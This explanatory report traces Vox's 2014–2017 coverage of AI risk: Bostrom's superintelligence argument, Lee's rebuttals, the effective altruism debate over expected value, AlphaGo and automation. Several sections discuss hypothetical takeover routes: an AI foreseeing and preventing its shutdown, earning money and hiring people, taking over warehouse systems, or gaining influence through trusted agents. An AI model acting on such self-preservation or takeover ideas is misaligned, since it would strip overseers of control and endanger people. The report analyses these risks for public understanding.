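# Vox's coverage of AI risk before Future Perfect, 2016 to 2017

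## Vox and its first articles on superintelligent AI

Vox is an American news and opinion website that Ezra Klein, Melissa Bell and Matthew Yglesias launched in April 2014. The founders wanted to give readers the background that daily news stories leave out, and the site became known for explainers, articles that introduce a subject from the beginning, often as questions and answers. In October 2018 Vox opened Future Perfect, a section written from the perspective of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. This report focuses on the period from August 2015, when the Vox reporter Dylan Matthews wrote a critical account of an effective altruism conference, to the launch of Future Perfect, and especially on 2016 and 2017. Vox writers had been arguing about the dangers of artificial intelligence since August 2014,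 when the site ran an interview with a philosopher who feared superintelligent machines, then a rebuttal by one of its own writers.

Weak AI, or narrow AI, does particular tasks, such as playing Go. Strong AI, or artificial general intelligence, would have the general range of human intellectual abilities. A superintelligence would far surpass the best human minds in nearly every field. AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes very large harm, up to human extinction. In *Existential Risks*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war would not meet this definition, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

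### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014. A month later, Matthews (2014) summarized its argument for Vox readers in *Oxford professor thinks artificial intelligence will destroy us all*. At some point, AI exceeds human intelligence and can increase its own, which sets off an "intelligence explosion". Such machines probably do not remain tools but pursue goals, which may be incompatible with human survival.

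Matthews pointed readers to the *Terminator* films for an idea of how this might go. Bostrom's own example, which Chen (2014) described in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, is a "paper-clip maximizer", a superintelligence whose only goal is to make more paper clips. It isn't hostile to people, but nobody thought to limit its goal, and it is capable enough to use everything within reach to pursue it.

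In a 2014 interview with Oxford University Press, Bostrom said that a superintelligent agent would foresee an attempt to switch it off and take precautions. He asked whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against us if every human had a little off-switch at the back of the neck.

The argument requires both that the system's goals are wrong and that the system is too capable for anyone to correct them. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* carefully states the worry about goals, which is that nobody knows how to give a powerful system a specific goal, and that there are theoretical reasons to expect machine learning to produce systems with goals other than the ones their developers trained them towards.

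According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, very few sceptical experts have written down, point by point, where they disagree with this case. Timothy B. Lee, a Vox writer and former computer science researcher at Princeton, tried something of the kind within days of the Vox interview. His article gave five reasons not to fear a machine takeover, which the engineering magazine Electronic Design set out with long quotations in *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014). All five concern what a superintelligence could do rather than what it would want, so if they fail, the article has no other argument against Bostrom.

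### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee began by claiming that intelligence takes more than computing power. He wrote that a brilliant English speaker locked in a room with stacks of books about Chinese would never become fluent, because people learn shades of meaning and social conventions only by dealing with Chinese speakers. Most of what one needs to know to solve hard problems "isn't written down anywhere", he argued, so theoretical reasoning alone is not enough to solve them.

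The example is much less convincing now that large language models exist. These models are about as close as engineers could get to the person in the room, since they learn mainly by predicting text, yet they write fluent Chinese. Developers later refine them with human feedback, but the models acquire most of their fluency before that.

The broader claim has held up better, and Lee still makes it. In 2025 he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA". *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in his newsletter Understanding AI, argued that living things are too complex for even the cleverest mind to predict fully, so experiments are eventually necessary, and these are slow and often go wrong. Lee also drew on the book's own argument that engineers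 grow AI systems rather than design them, and therefore cannot foresee how they will behave. If complexity makes AI systems unpredictable, he asked, why would it not also make new organisms unpredictable to an AI trying to design them?

Lee had made the same point about rockets in the comments on an earlier Understanding AI article. Every simulation of a launch rests on simplifying assumptions, he wrote, and only a physical test shows whether they are right. A supplier may also send a part that does not match its specification. A reader gave a good answer: engineers design skyscrapers by calculating from past data, and they get even a new design right the first time without testing prototypes to collapse. An AI would have the same data. It could still run some tests, as long as they were few and fast enough for it to stay ahead of people.

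Lee's remaining claim is that the need for experiments would slow an AI down, and how much depends on the field. It hardly slows an AI in programming or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it would slow one a good deal in biology. AI systems are also no longer limited to conversation. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, describes a second phase of the AI boom organised around "agency", after a first phase of machines that could speak but not act. A system that can act can collect some of the unwritten information for itself.

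### Machines that need people

Lee also argued that computers depend on humans for energy, raw materials and repair. He thought robots were unlikely to take over that work because it would lead to an infinite regress. Robots able to build and service all the world's machines would be extremely complex, and still more robots would have to service them. Evolution solved this problem with the cell, a fairly simple building block that copies itself, but robots have no equivalent.

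The regress is the weak part of this. It would be infinite only if every robot needed a more complicated one to repair it, but two robots of the same design could repair each other, much as surgeons operate on surgeons. Full independence requires a group of machines that together make all their own parts, including computer chips. Nobody has built such a group, and doing so would be enormously hard, but it is a finite engineering problem.

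Bostrom answered that the machine does not need a body of its own at the start. He said in the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* that the danger lies in the mind, and that "where there is a superintelligent will, there can most likely be found a way". Readers of another article in Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, suggested that an AI could earn money at remote jobs and hire people in cities where it has no physical presence. They also suggested it could take over the software of an Amazon warehouse, where the staff follow the system's packing instructions.

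Lee worked through a case in which an AI has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers, and wants to build an army. He argued that a large factory would need a permit almost anywhere in the developed world, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Recruits would work out what they were building, and some would tell the government. A remote island would need ports and an airport before the first factory could be built, and small secret workshops could not produce heavy weapons. He granted that a superintelligence might think of something he could not.

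This argument is a persuasive reply to the robot army scenario. It is much weaker against a slower route, in which companies and armed forces hand over their machinery because they benefit from doing so. Lee conceded to a reader that if people put AI in charge of everything and it turns against them, they are in trouble. His remedy was to keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure. Another reader pointed out that this would mean giving up much of what AI and robots could produce in the physical world. In 2014 Lee had predicted that humans would control the machinery, but by this stage he was recommending that they do so.

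In 2026, AI systems still depend on people to run the chip factories and repair the power lines. This dependence protects humanity only while it lasts, and only against a system that must keep running to carry out its plans.

### Brains and weather

Bostrom and others had suggested that scientists might reach machine intelligence by copying a human brain in software. Lee objected that neurons are complex analogue systems, which nobody can model as precisely as digital circuits, and that slight errors in each neuron would add up to a wildly inaccurate simulation. Weather forecasts go wrong in the same way, because small early errors grow over time.

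Lee had been making this argument since 2011, when Gizmodo picked it up in *Your brain will never turn into software*. He said that one computer can imitate another because a designer wrote down which details matter, and nobody wrote such a specification for the brain. The economist Robin Hanson had already written a strong reply, *Signal Mappers Decouple*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that brains, unlike the weather, process signals, and that a signal processor works only if it keeps its signals separate from the far larger amount of other physical detail in it. People still function after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of drugs, so he concluded that most of the physical detail in a brain cannot matter much. He added that the copy need not be exact, because software brains that performed like people on mild drugs could do most jobs.

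Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, responded with the example of protein folding. Biologists know the chemistry, he wrote, but even the most powerful computers are unlikely to predict the folded shape of an arbitrary protein "within our lifetimes", because the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Commenters at once pointed out, correctly, that a problem can be hard in the worst case without being hard for the proteins that occur in nature. Within ten years, DeepMind's program AlphaFold was predicting the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It learned from known structures instead of simulating the folding step by step.

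Another commenter distinguished predicting what a particular brain will do from running a brain that works, which Lee had treated as the same thing. This distinction seems decisive against the weather comparison. A forecast that misses next month's storm still simulates realistic weather, and a simulated mind could likewise diverge from the original brain and go on thinking.

Lee's argument looks stronger on the practical difficulty of brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. The key findings of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* state that nobody has yet recorded the whole brain of any organism at the level of single neurons. Faithful models of brains with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, may be possible within the decade, but a human brain has about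 a million times as many neurons as a fly's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades off and assumes it will eventually happen. The main obstacle in the 2025 findings is a shortage of experimental data, whereas Lee's objection was that errors would snowball.

A dispute in 2026 showed how easy it is to overstate progress in brain emulation. The company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly using a model of over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. Two weeks later, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team made a simulated fly body walk by training a network to connect it to the wiring of a worm's brain, which has about 300 neurons. Since a worm's wiring can also make the body walk, walking is poor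 evidence that a fly's brain has been copied. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that Eon's model was not a full copy.

None of this bears much on AI risk any more, because capable AI was developed in a different way. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces the networks behind today's systems to a very crude picture of the neuron, the on-off logic device that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed. Lee had expected in 2011 that strong AI, if it ever came, would come from understanding the brain at a high level and rebuilding it in conventional software. That did not happen either. Developers instead trained very large networks without understanding in any detail how the brain or the networks work.

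### Relationships and power

Lee illustrated his fourth reason with a picture of the five most recent American presidents. He wrote that societies do not choose scientists, philosophers or chess prodigies to run them. He argued that taking over the world would need the cooperation of thousands of people, and that a computer would be no better than a human scientist at enlisting them in an evil plot. He gave a better example in his 2025 review, where he noted that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War but did not gain significant political power, which stayed with Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman.

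Bostrom's reply to this argument, which he gave to Chen, was that people wrongly picture a superintelligence as a particularly clever maths nerd. By definition it would surpass the best humans in nearly every field, and persuasion and bargaining are fields. Lee's examples also compare humans with one another, and human abilities lie close together. Bostrom compares humans with apes, and chimpanzees live only where people let them, even though they have relationships too.

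Defining such a system does not show that it will exist, though, and Lee doubts that being clever makes an AI much more persuasive. He wrote that people listen to those they trust, and listen more face to face than by phone or text, whereas an AI starts with no friends and no face. There is a similar disagreement in a discussion of *The Bullseye Framework*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. One side noted that running a multinational company, which people will want AI to do, takes many of the same skills as gaining control over people. The other thought that anyone trying to take over would have to be close to the best at all of those skills at once, which hardly any human is.

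The conditions Lee's argument started from have changed since 2014. Chatbots now write in a conversational and personal way, and many people consult them every day and trust the answers. Companies are building agents to do office work, where they would deal with colleagues and customers. An AI in that position could ask for ordinary things from people used to following its suggestions, without having to recruit strangers to an evil plan. No one has shown that this could give an AI control over a government, and Lee's example of wartime scientists is a good reason not to assume it could.

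### When intelligence is cheap

Lee's last reason was economic. He argued that intelligence becomes less valuable as it becomes more common, and that naturally scarce resources (land, energy and minerals) will be worth the most.

This is sound enough as economics but odd as comfort, because most people live by selling their labour, and its price would have collapsed. Luke Drago, on the Limitless Podcast, calls the result the "intelligence curse": governments and companies have always needed ordinary people, and if AI can do most of the work, they lose that incentive to look after them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists among the dangers a takeover by whichever humans control the superintelligence. A paper-clip maximizer would also try to acquire land, energy and minerals, and their rising price does not determine who ends up holding them.

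Lee later developed a better argument contained in this one. If intelligence is abundant, no single system has a monopoly on it. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and rival laboratories to catch up within months. A person playing against a chess computer can win about half the time by running a copy of the same program. Similarly, people could get help from other AI systems against a rogue one. In 2025, Understanding AI framed the question as whether the best AI will become dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI".

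This is Lee's most serious reply to Bostrom, but it assumes that the advisers don't share the rogue system's fault and that no developer gets far ahead of the rest. The first assumption is uncertain when companies train their systems by similar methods, and AI Impacts describes the danger as coming from a whole set of badly motivated systems. The second could fail if AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply, because a lead of a few months could then be very large. Matthews had described this kind of self-improvement to Vox readers in 2014. In 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a statement whose signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

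## Dylan Matthews's 2015 report from Effective Altruism Global

A year after Lee asked whether a superintelligence could take over the world, Matthews asked whether people who want to do as much good as possible should spend their money on preventing such a takeover.

### A weekend at Google

Effective altruists compare ways of helping by how much good they do for the money. *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), the text of a talk by Jeff Kaufman, gives an example. Britain's National Health Service will pay up to about $50,000 for a treatment that adds a year of healthy life. The charity evaluator GiveWell very roughly estimated that providing a healthy year through deworming tablets in poor countries costs $75, and that saving a life with bednets against malaria costs about $2,300. Effective altruists also compare whole causes, including poverty, animal suffering and existential risk, by asking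 how much is at stake, how many people already work on the problem and how much difference more work would make.

Kaufman spoke at Effective Altruism Global, a conference held at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015. His index of the recordings, *EA Global Videos* (2015), lists Matthews on a panel about the media. On 10 August, Vox published Matthews's account of the weekend, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). According to its subtitle, he came away worried.

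Matthews was a sympathetic critic who wrote that effective altruism's central idea had already saved lives and praised the movement's work on factory farming. Ryan Carey, in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, objected to much of the article but said that about half of his favourite journalism on the movement was by Matthews. Matthews also worried about charities that exist mainly to expand the movement, but the replies dealt mostly with what he said about AI.

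### Was AI displacing poverty?

Matthews wrote that effective altruism had begun mostly as a fight against global poverty but was increasingly turning to computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quoted his description of a panel on AI risk as the "most hyped event" of the weekend. The panel's speakers included Elon Musk, Bostrom and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley. Several attendees told Matthews that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

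The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015) that AI looked dominant only because people everywhere else ignored it. In a survey of 813 effective altruists, 211 had given to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the main charity working on AI risk. Global poverty ranked first among ten causes and AI fifth, even though websites concerned with AI had done the most to publicise the survey. Alexander, who had not attended the conference, counted about thirty events on its programme, including one on AI and two on existential risk in general. He estimated spending on AI risk at less than $5 million a year, compared with about $50 billion in donations for global poverty.

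These are good figures on the size of the AI camp, but Matthews was mainly describing a trend. A commenter on the post pointed out that even a small cause can be in the process of taking over a movement. Alexander answered that AI's share was probably falling, because people worried about existential risk had helped start the movement and others had joined since. He had no statistics on this because the survey had run only once.

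Matthews turned out to be right that effective altruism was moving towards AI risk. In 2018, according to *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, only about 5% of grants from Open Philanthropy, the movement's leading funder, went to AI risk, and most effective altruists still did not put AI first. But interest was growing, and quite a few people were considering changing careers to work on it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours later judged AI a bigger threat to humanity's long-term future than any other issue that it knew of. Its *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* estimated that spending to reduce the worst risks from AI had reached about $50 million in 2020, at least ten times Alexander's figure for 2015.

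Matthews's account of the movement's beginnings was less accurate, because concern about extinction was there from the start. Toby Ord founded the anti-poverty group Giving What We Can in 2009, but a year earlier he had written a paper on low-probability risks with researchers from Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

Kaufman thought that advocates of AI work were wrong about its importance, but in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015) he argued that they did little harm to other causes. In his view, most people who gave to AI charities would otherwise have spent the money on themselves. A few switched from Oxfam to MIRI, he argued, but far more people joined the movement and began giving heavily to poverty charities. Kaufman had no figures for this. His argument is plausible for a young movement that was recruiting new donors, but less so for a large foundation with a fixed budget, where more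 money for AI means less for something else.

Other effective altruists replied that choosing which problem to work on had always been half the project, and that the movement had room for people who chose differently. They agreed with Matthews that nobody should call poverty a rounding error. Children who escape hunger and disease grow up better educated and more productive, so relieving poverty also matters to people who care mainly about the long run.

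### The members and their motives

Matthews blamed the shift on the movement's membership, which was very white, very male and drawn largely from the technology industry. He thought its ideas increasingly reflected its members' class and interests. He wrote that computer science graduates had persuaded one another that "the best way to save the world is to do computer science research".

Rob Wiblin, who had spoken at the conference, disputed Matthews's facts in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*. He wrote that the first people to worry about AI were more often mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers, and that computer scientists had been relatively hard to convince. Wiblin himself had studied genetics and economics. He also argued that believing in AI risk was not flattering, because most early believers saw no solution and thought themselves unqualified to look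 for one. Nearly all of those he knew had previously expected to do a lot of good in another cause, such as poverty or factory farming.

Wiblin also objected to the form of the argument. If chefs and musicians were the ones worried about AI, they would have no professional interest in it, but few people would find their worry more convincing than a computer scientist's. If bias disqualifies experts and lack of expertise disqualifies everyone else, no one's concern can ever be evidence.

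Wiblin is right that people's motives for believing in a danger do not show whether it exists. He has a weaker answer to the milder complaint that a group of similar people will miss things. Mathematicians and philosophers enjoy abstract problems as much as programmers do, and all of them might overrate one. But critics could raise the same suspicion about any cause, including the animal welfare work that Matthews admired. In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, Alexander imagined a critic telling effective altruists to stop talking about chickens if they wanted to attract anyone besides white men.

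### Multiplying by 10^52

Much of the argument over the article was about expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving 100 lives has an expected value of ten lives saved.

Matthews set out the case for working to reduce existential risk in a passage that Boing Boing (2015) reprinted. About 108 billion people have lived so far. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will be about 3 quadrillion, and everyone born up to 2015 will make up 0.0036% of it. Bostrom estimated that the future could contain 10^52 lives of 100 years each if people learn to travel between solar systems and emulate human brains in computers.

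Bostrom then gave this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves an expected 10^50 lives. He imagined reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point", or 10^-20, which would save an expected 10^30 lives. He wrote that such a reduction is "worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10^20 lives, which understates his own result by a factor of ten billion.

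Matthews's paraphrase lowered the estimate further. He wrote that the reduction in risk would save "100 billion more lives" than preventing the genocide of a billion people. Bostrom had multiplied these two numbers, and adding them instead lowers the total from 10^20 lives to about 10^11. Matthews also gave the reduction as 10^-17 percent, ten times Bostrom's figure. His objection would apply equally to the correct numbers.

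Bostrom also gave a more modest estimate, which David Thorstad quotes in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. It leaves out space travel and digital minds and assumes 10^16 future lives, so reducing the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad argues in his series that estimates of this kind are inflated.

At $2,300 a life, a $1,000 donation to a bednet charity saves about 0.43 of a life. The table shows how much the same $1,000 would have to reduce extinction risk to do equally well.

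| Lives at stake | Reduction that equals $1,000 of bednets |
| --- | --- |
| People alive in 2015 (about 7.4 billion) | 1 in 17 billion |
| Bostrom's modest estimate (10^16) | 1 in 23 quadrillion |
| Bostrom's large estimate, at a 1% chance (10^50) | 1 in 2.3 × 10^50 |

The first row leaves out future people. On that basis, a billion dollars of research would match bednets if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.006 percentage points. Someone who thinks that AI has a serious chance of killing everyone, and that research could reduce that risk, can therefore make the case for it without Bostrom's enormous numbers. Carey added that future people need not count equally with the living. If each of the next dozen generations mattered only a tenth as much as the present one, together they would still matter more than the present one.

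Matthews objected that the probabilities in such calculations are "literally just made up". Giving $1,000 to MIRI might reduce the risk by 10^-17, which would make it a brilliant donation, or by a number with dozens more zeros after the decimal point, which would make it worthless. He did not believe anyone understood the risks well enough to say which.

Alexander counted the zeros in Matthews's smaller number, got 10^-66, and replied that nothing is ever that unlikely. He illustrated the number with a story about an AI researcher who, in quick succession, is sucked up by a tornado, struck by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists. A newspaper then lands on his face, reporting that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied for the presidency and that the researcher has won the lottery for the second time running. Alexander multiplied the chances together and got 10^-65, ten times the probability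 Matthews had suggested for the donation. He had put the chance of a Trump–Sanders election at one in 10,000, which looked too low within a year, when the Republicans nominated Trump. But guesses like this are wrong by a few zeros, while Matthews's two numbers differed by almost fifty zeros.

Alexander's reply refutes 10^-66 as the chance that a donation helps, but it does not show that the donation helps more than it hurts. Matthews had pointed out that the obvious way to work on the problem was to do more AI research, which might itself cause the disaster. If a donation has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction and a similar chance of causing it, its value depends on the difference between those chances, which could be tiny or negative even though neither chance is absurdly small.

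### The wizard

When Matthews raised his doubts at the conference, people commonly answered that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing AI risk is worth more than fighting poverty, because so many future lives depend on it. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reproduces his response, in which he imagines a wizard who says that humans are about to go extinct unless someone gives him $10 to cast a spell. If there is a 10^-17 percent chance that the wizard is telling the truth, and 10^52 future lives are at stake, the expected benefit is 10^33 lives (Matthews wrote 10^32), so anyone who follows the reasoning has to pay him, and the next wizard as well. Matthews concluded that people could use this logic to defend just about anything.

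Philosophers call this problem Pascal's Mugging. Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, introduced the name in *Pascal's Mugging*, though Matthews credited the problem to Bostrom. Bostrom (2009) later wrote *Pascal's mugging*, a dialogue in which a mugger talks Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. As Carey noted, Yudkowsky presented the problem as an unsolved puzzle and did not recommend paying the mugger.

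MIRI rejected this sort of reasoning. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) stated that catastrophe from AI was highly probable if nobody tried to avert it, and that MIRI would prioritize other research if it thought the risk very unlikely. MIRI did not want anyone to donate "just in case". It also corrected a misunderstanding about the superintelligence panel, where Bostrom had said that people had a "low" probability of making a difference. Matthews seems to have taken this as an admission that the whole cause was speculative. Bostrom told MIRI he had meant that any one person in the audience was very unlikely to save the world, and he compared the work to volunteering in a presidential campaign.

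The comparison with campaign volunteering is a good one. Carey quoted Wiblin's estimate that a single volunteer has between a one-in-100,000 and a one-in-10-million chance of swinging a presidential election, yet people don't usually consider volunteers irrational. The election will certainly take place and the volunteers' efforts add up, whereas the wizard's story is almost certainly false, however many people pay him. Work on AI risk is like volunteering for a campaign if the danger is real and research can reduce it.

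Matthews spent only a paragraph on whether the danger is real. He wondered whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence alone would let a machine dominate people (one of Lee's doubts in 2014), whether AI might remain just a tool, and what it would mean for a machine to be friendly. Carey replied that being unsure about these questions is a reason to guess nearer 50% than zero. This is reasonable for each question separately. But if disaster required four independent things to be true, each with a 50% chance, its probability would be about 6%, which is much lower than Carey suggested but still far higher than the wizard's odds.

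So the wizard example fails against MIRI's case but works against the argument Matthews heard. Another attendee confirmed under Carey's post that people at the conference had reasoned this way, and Bostrom's sentence about a billionth of a billionth is open to the same objection. Philosophers have continued to worry about the problem. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a new mugger who uses research on existential risk to exploit a descendant of Pascal's.

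### Finding out whether the research helps

Kaufman had made a stronger case than Matthews for doubting that anyone could show the research would work. In his conference talk, he said that people succeed when they can find out whether what they are doing works. Charities have trouble with this because donors are not the ones who receive the help, but charities working on poverty can run experiments, or give people money and let them choose what they need. AI risk researchers had no equivalent. They could reason that a safe AI would need certain properties, work out which theorems would help to provide them, and prove the theorems. If they had picked the wrong mathematics, they would have no way to find out, and their work would still seem to be going well.

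In the comments under his post, Carey listed what the field had achieved by 2015. MIRI had made interesting theoretical discoveries about cooperation and decision theory. Other groups had attracted millions of dollars from wealthy donors, brought together dozens of AI experts and met senior officials in Britain and Germany. Bostrom had written a popular book. Carey admitted that none of this yet showed how to build a friendly AI, but he thought the young, fast-growing field had a fair chance of finding out. He also denied that the work was only AI research that might backfire, since it included forecasting, talking to politicians and trying to make safety advance faster than raw capability.

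Money, meetings and a successful book show that a field is growing, but not that it is lowering the risk. MIRI compared its work to putting part of each month's pay into a child's college fund, where no single payment matters much but the total does. Unlike a saver, who can check the balance, MIRI could not measure its total progress.

Matthews was right on this point about 2015. His point counts against anyone who was sure that AI research was the best use of a donation, but much less against spending a few million dollars a year on a problem that hardly anyone was studying. Alexander, one of Matthews's sharpest critics, gave less than a third of his own donations to AI causes. He wrote in *Figure/Ground Illusions* that when people asked him whether they should donate to these causes, he told them he didn't know.

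## How Vox covered AlphaGo, automation and the Musk–Zuckerberg dispute

When Matthews wondered in August 2015 whether human-level AI was possible, no computer had beaten a professional Go player in an even game. Seven months later, a program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind, Google's AI company, announced in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. The Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) noted that nobody yet knew how the program would do against the very best players. In March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who held 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul. Lee won the fourth game, after AlphaGo had already secured the match. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) credits his win to a brilliant 78th move and AlphaGo's mistake on the next move.

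Go has too many possible games for a computer to examine them all. AlphaGo used one neural network, trained on the games of strong human players, to suggest promising moves. A second, trained on games AlphaGo had played against itself, estimated which side was likely to win from a given position. The program used both networks to guide its search of the likely continuations, then played the move it had explored most.

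Vox wrote that AlphaGo's milestone "was supposed to be 10 years away". MediaPost's *AlphaGo Might Be The Most Effective Marketing Campaign Ever* quotes this phrase but nothing else from the Vox article, and gives neither its writer nor its headline. Searches did not find the article, so it is unclear whether Vox drew any conclusion about AI risk from the match.

The ten-year figure was a fair summary of expert opinion. Engelking wrote in *Go, Go AlphaGo* that AI experts had thought even 2030 would be a stretch. Experts had been wrong by ten years or more about a well-defined problem in their own field. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that strong AI is many decades away, but a much weaker reason to think it is close, because forecasters have also predicted progress too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer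 would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took nearly forty.

The computer scientist Michael Littman argued in Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* that the match was no cause for alarm. He compared thinking to diving. Divers using fins, weights and inflatable bags have reached 702 feet, more than twice as deep as unaided divers, and people in machines have reached the bottom of the sea. Computers likewise outdo people at particular mental tasks. They have stored 13 trillion digits of pi, while the human record for memorising them is 70,000. Littman thought Go might be another such task. Google also cautioned after the match that general AI was still a long way off.

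Littman was right about AlphaGo itself, which was weak AI and could not have played draughts, but the method behind it was more general. Good Go players choose many of their moves by intuition and cannot fully explain them, so no programmer could have written rules for playing as they do. AlphaGo learned from examples and practice. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which reached a superhuman level at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) starting with only the rules.

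Board games, however, are unusually easy for a computer to practise, because it can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine who won each one. Biology and politics have no equivalent, and they are closer to what Timothy B. Lee had in mind in 2014 when he doubted that intelligence alone could solve hard problems.

### Robots and jobs

A machine that can learn a skill nobody can write down could also take over much paid work. Forecasts of mass job loss were common before AlphaGo. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of being automated. R Street's *End the 'robots are coming for your job' panic*, which disagreed with such forecasts, cited the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa's prediction that unemployment would pass 70% within the next century.

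Vox published the opposite view on 27 July 2015, two weeks before Matthews's article on effective altruism, when Yglesias (2015) argued in *The automation myth* that the American economy had too little automation. He defined productivity as the total work done divided by the number of people employed. If robots were replacing workers, fewer people would be producing as much as before, and productivity would be rising fast. Instead, it was rising more slowly than in the past.

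Earlier periods of rapid automation had not caused mass unemployment either. American output per worker grew fastest between 1948 and 1973, when refrigerators put milkmen out of work and automatic switches replaced telephone operators. Yglesias pointed out that the number of people in work grew by more than 50% over this period and that wages comfortably outpaced inflation. The average worker's hours also fell, from about 1,909 a year in 1950 to 1,797 in 1973.

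He thought the slowdown since then had cost Americans more than rising inequality had. President Obama's economic advisers had calculated that the average household's income would be $30,000 higher if productivity had kept growing at its post-war pace, but only $9,000 higher if inequality had stayed at its 1973 level.

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, objected that official productivity figures are based on gross domestic product and miss much of what Silicon Valley does. Yglesias answered that productivity means producing things people pay for. He wrote that he enjoyed free jokes on Twitter, but that feeding and housing a baby takes money. He was right about jobs, because an app that entertains someone for an evening hasn't replaced a worker, though free apps may well make people better off than the statistics suggest.

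A better objection is that a lot of automation can go unnoticed in the productivity figures if displaced workers move into low-wage jobs. Yglesias had come close to this himself in another Vox post, which Afflictor's *Will Automation Take Your Job Away?* quotes. There he reported the economist David Autor's view that automation pushes people into "a menial low-wage job" rather than leaving them idle. Suppose ten factory workers each produce $100 of goods an hour. New machines let five of them produce the same total, and the other five find work in restaurants, where each produces $40 an hour. Productivity in the factory has doubled, but the average for all ten people has risen only from $100 to $120.

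The average still rises in this example, so the objection doesn't refute the argument. Slow productivity growth was decent evidence that robots were not replacing American workers unusually fast in the years before 2015.

Productivity statistics from 2015 were much poorer evidence about the future than about the present. Yglesias conceded that faster computer chips might yet bring "a massive leap forward in productivity". Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* complained that his headline did not match his article, and stated the claim more carefully, saying that robots are not taking jobs "at least, not yet". The Federalist's *5 Things Matt Yglesias Gets Wrong About Automation* (2015) began with a worry about the future that those statistics could not settle. It described a teenager in the television drama *Humans* who sees no point in choosing a career, because robots can do pretty much everything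 that people can.

Yglesias's reply to people who feared a world like hers was that robots "are never going to take all the jobs". He expected less work rather than none, and thought sensible policies could turn that into earlier retirement, longer holidays and more parental leave. But his only reason for ruling out a world without work was that the change would be unrealistically large. Strong AI could do almost any intellectual job, so he needed to explain either why nobody would build it or why employers would keep paying people anyway, and he did neither. The article does not discuss AI risk, and its only comment on the thinking computers of science fiction is that they may come to pass some day, "who knows?".

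Vox was still making the same case two years later. Its November 2017 video, *The big debate about the future of work, explained*, lists Yglesias's article and Frey and Osborne's paper among its sources. According to the video's description, some people in Silicon Valley wanted the government to guarantee everyone a minimum income because they expected work to become scarce. Many economists were sceptical, since the economy has never had a fixed amount of work and there was no sign of a productivity boom. The description doesn't mention AI risk. The video seems to have circulated first as *Why the rise of the robots won't mean the end of work* (2017), and the robotics site Robohub shared it with the quotation "For now, at least, we have better things to worry about."

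On the day Robohub shared the video, Vox also released a podcast, *Ai-jen Poo* (2017). Poo, who organises domestic workers, thought discussions of the future of work paid too much attention to robots. She said home care was growing five times as fast as any other job, and she expected child care and elder care to be the largest occupation in the American economy by 2030.

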